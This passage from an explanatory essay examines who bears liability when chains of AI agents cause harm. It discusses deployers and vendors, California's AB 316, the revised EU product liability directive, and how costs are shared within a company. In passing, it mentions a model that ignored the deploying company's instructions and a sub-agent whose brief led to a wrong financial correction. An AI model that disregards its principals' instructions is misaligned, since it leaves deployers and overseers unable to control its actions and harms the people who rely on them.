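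The evidence on how authorisers behave is weaker, because only cents were at stake for the participants. They also had no employer to answer to and no log that could be used to expose them. A manager might be more careful than they were if the company recorded the manager's instructions.

### The deploying company and its suppliers

One view is that the company that deploys a chain of agents should bear full responsibility for it, however long it is. Schneier (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, so that a company answers for them as it would for human staff. The company chose the chain, profits from it and can switch it off. An underpaid supplier or a misled customer knows whom to sue without finding out which sub-agent failed. If responsibility shrank with every hand-over, a company could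 reduce its liability by adding agents.

The other view is that builders, platform vendors and model developers should share the responsibility, because they control things the deploying company does not. A company can't retrain the model that ignored its instructions. It may not know that its data platform silently leaves out another agent's tools when a user lacks access. If only deployers are held responsible, the vendor has less reason to change such defaults, and a small customer has little power to demand a change.

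California has already adopted parts of both views. According to DLA Piper, a 2025 law, AB 316, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in a civil case that the AI did so autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and each party's share of the fault. A company sued over a sub-agent's actions could therefore still argue that the vendor that supplied it was at fault.

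Others want to extend liability further. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties called for the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability. According to Insure Your Agent, a revised EU directive on defective products, which applies from December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product and lets people sue without proving fault. The directive would not help the underpaid supplier, because it covers harm to individuals, such as injury or damaged property, and not a business's financial losses.

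The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about whom the victim can sue and the other about who should finally bear the cost. The rules on human sub-agents treat these questions separately. The principal is liable to outsiders, and the appointing agent is liable to the principal. The same arrangement would work well for software. The company would pay the supplier its €9,000 and then recover a share from the vendor if the vendor's product was at fault. Since the orchestrator can't be liable to the company, the company has to recover that share through its contract with the orchestrator's vendor. A standard contract that caps the vendor's liability may let the company recover very little, which is the best argument for not leaving the matter to contracts alone.

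Inside the company, the accountant should be responsible for the request and for anything in the result that an accountant could reasonably have checked. Clicking the last of 300 approval prompts is poor evidence that an employee accepted responsibility for what followed. The colleague who approved corrections in advance, and the manager who allowed this without limiting the size of the corrections, made the more important decisions.

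Sharing the cost also requires proof of where the fault lay, and ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Amazon Injunction* notes that an outside provider may control some of the records. If the vendor has the only copy of the brief the assistant wrote, the company needs a right to see it before it can show that the brief, rather than the colleague's advance approval, led to the wrong correction.
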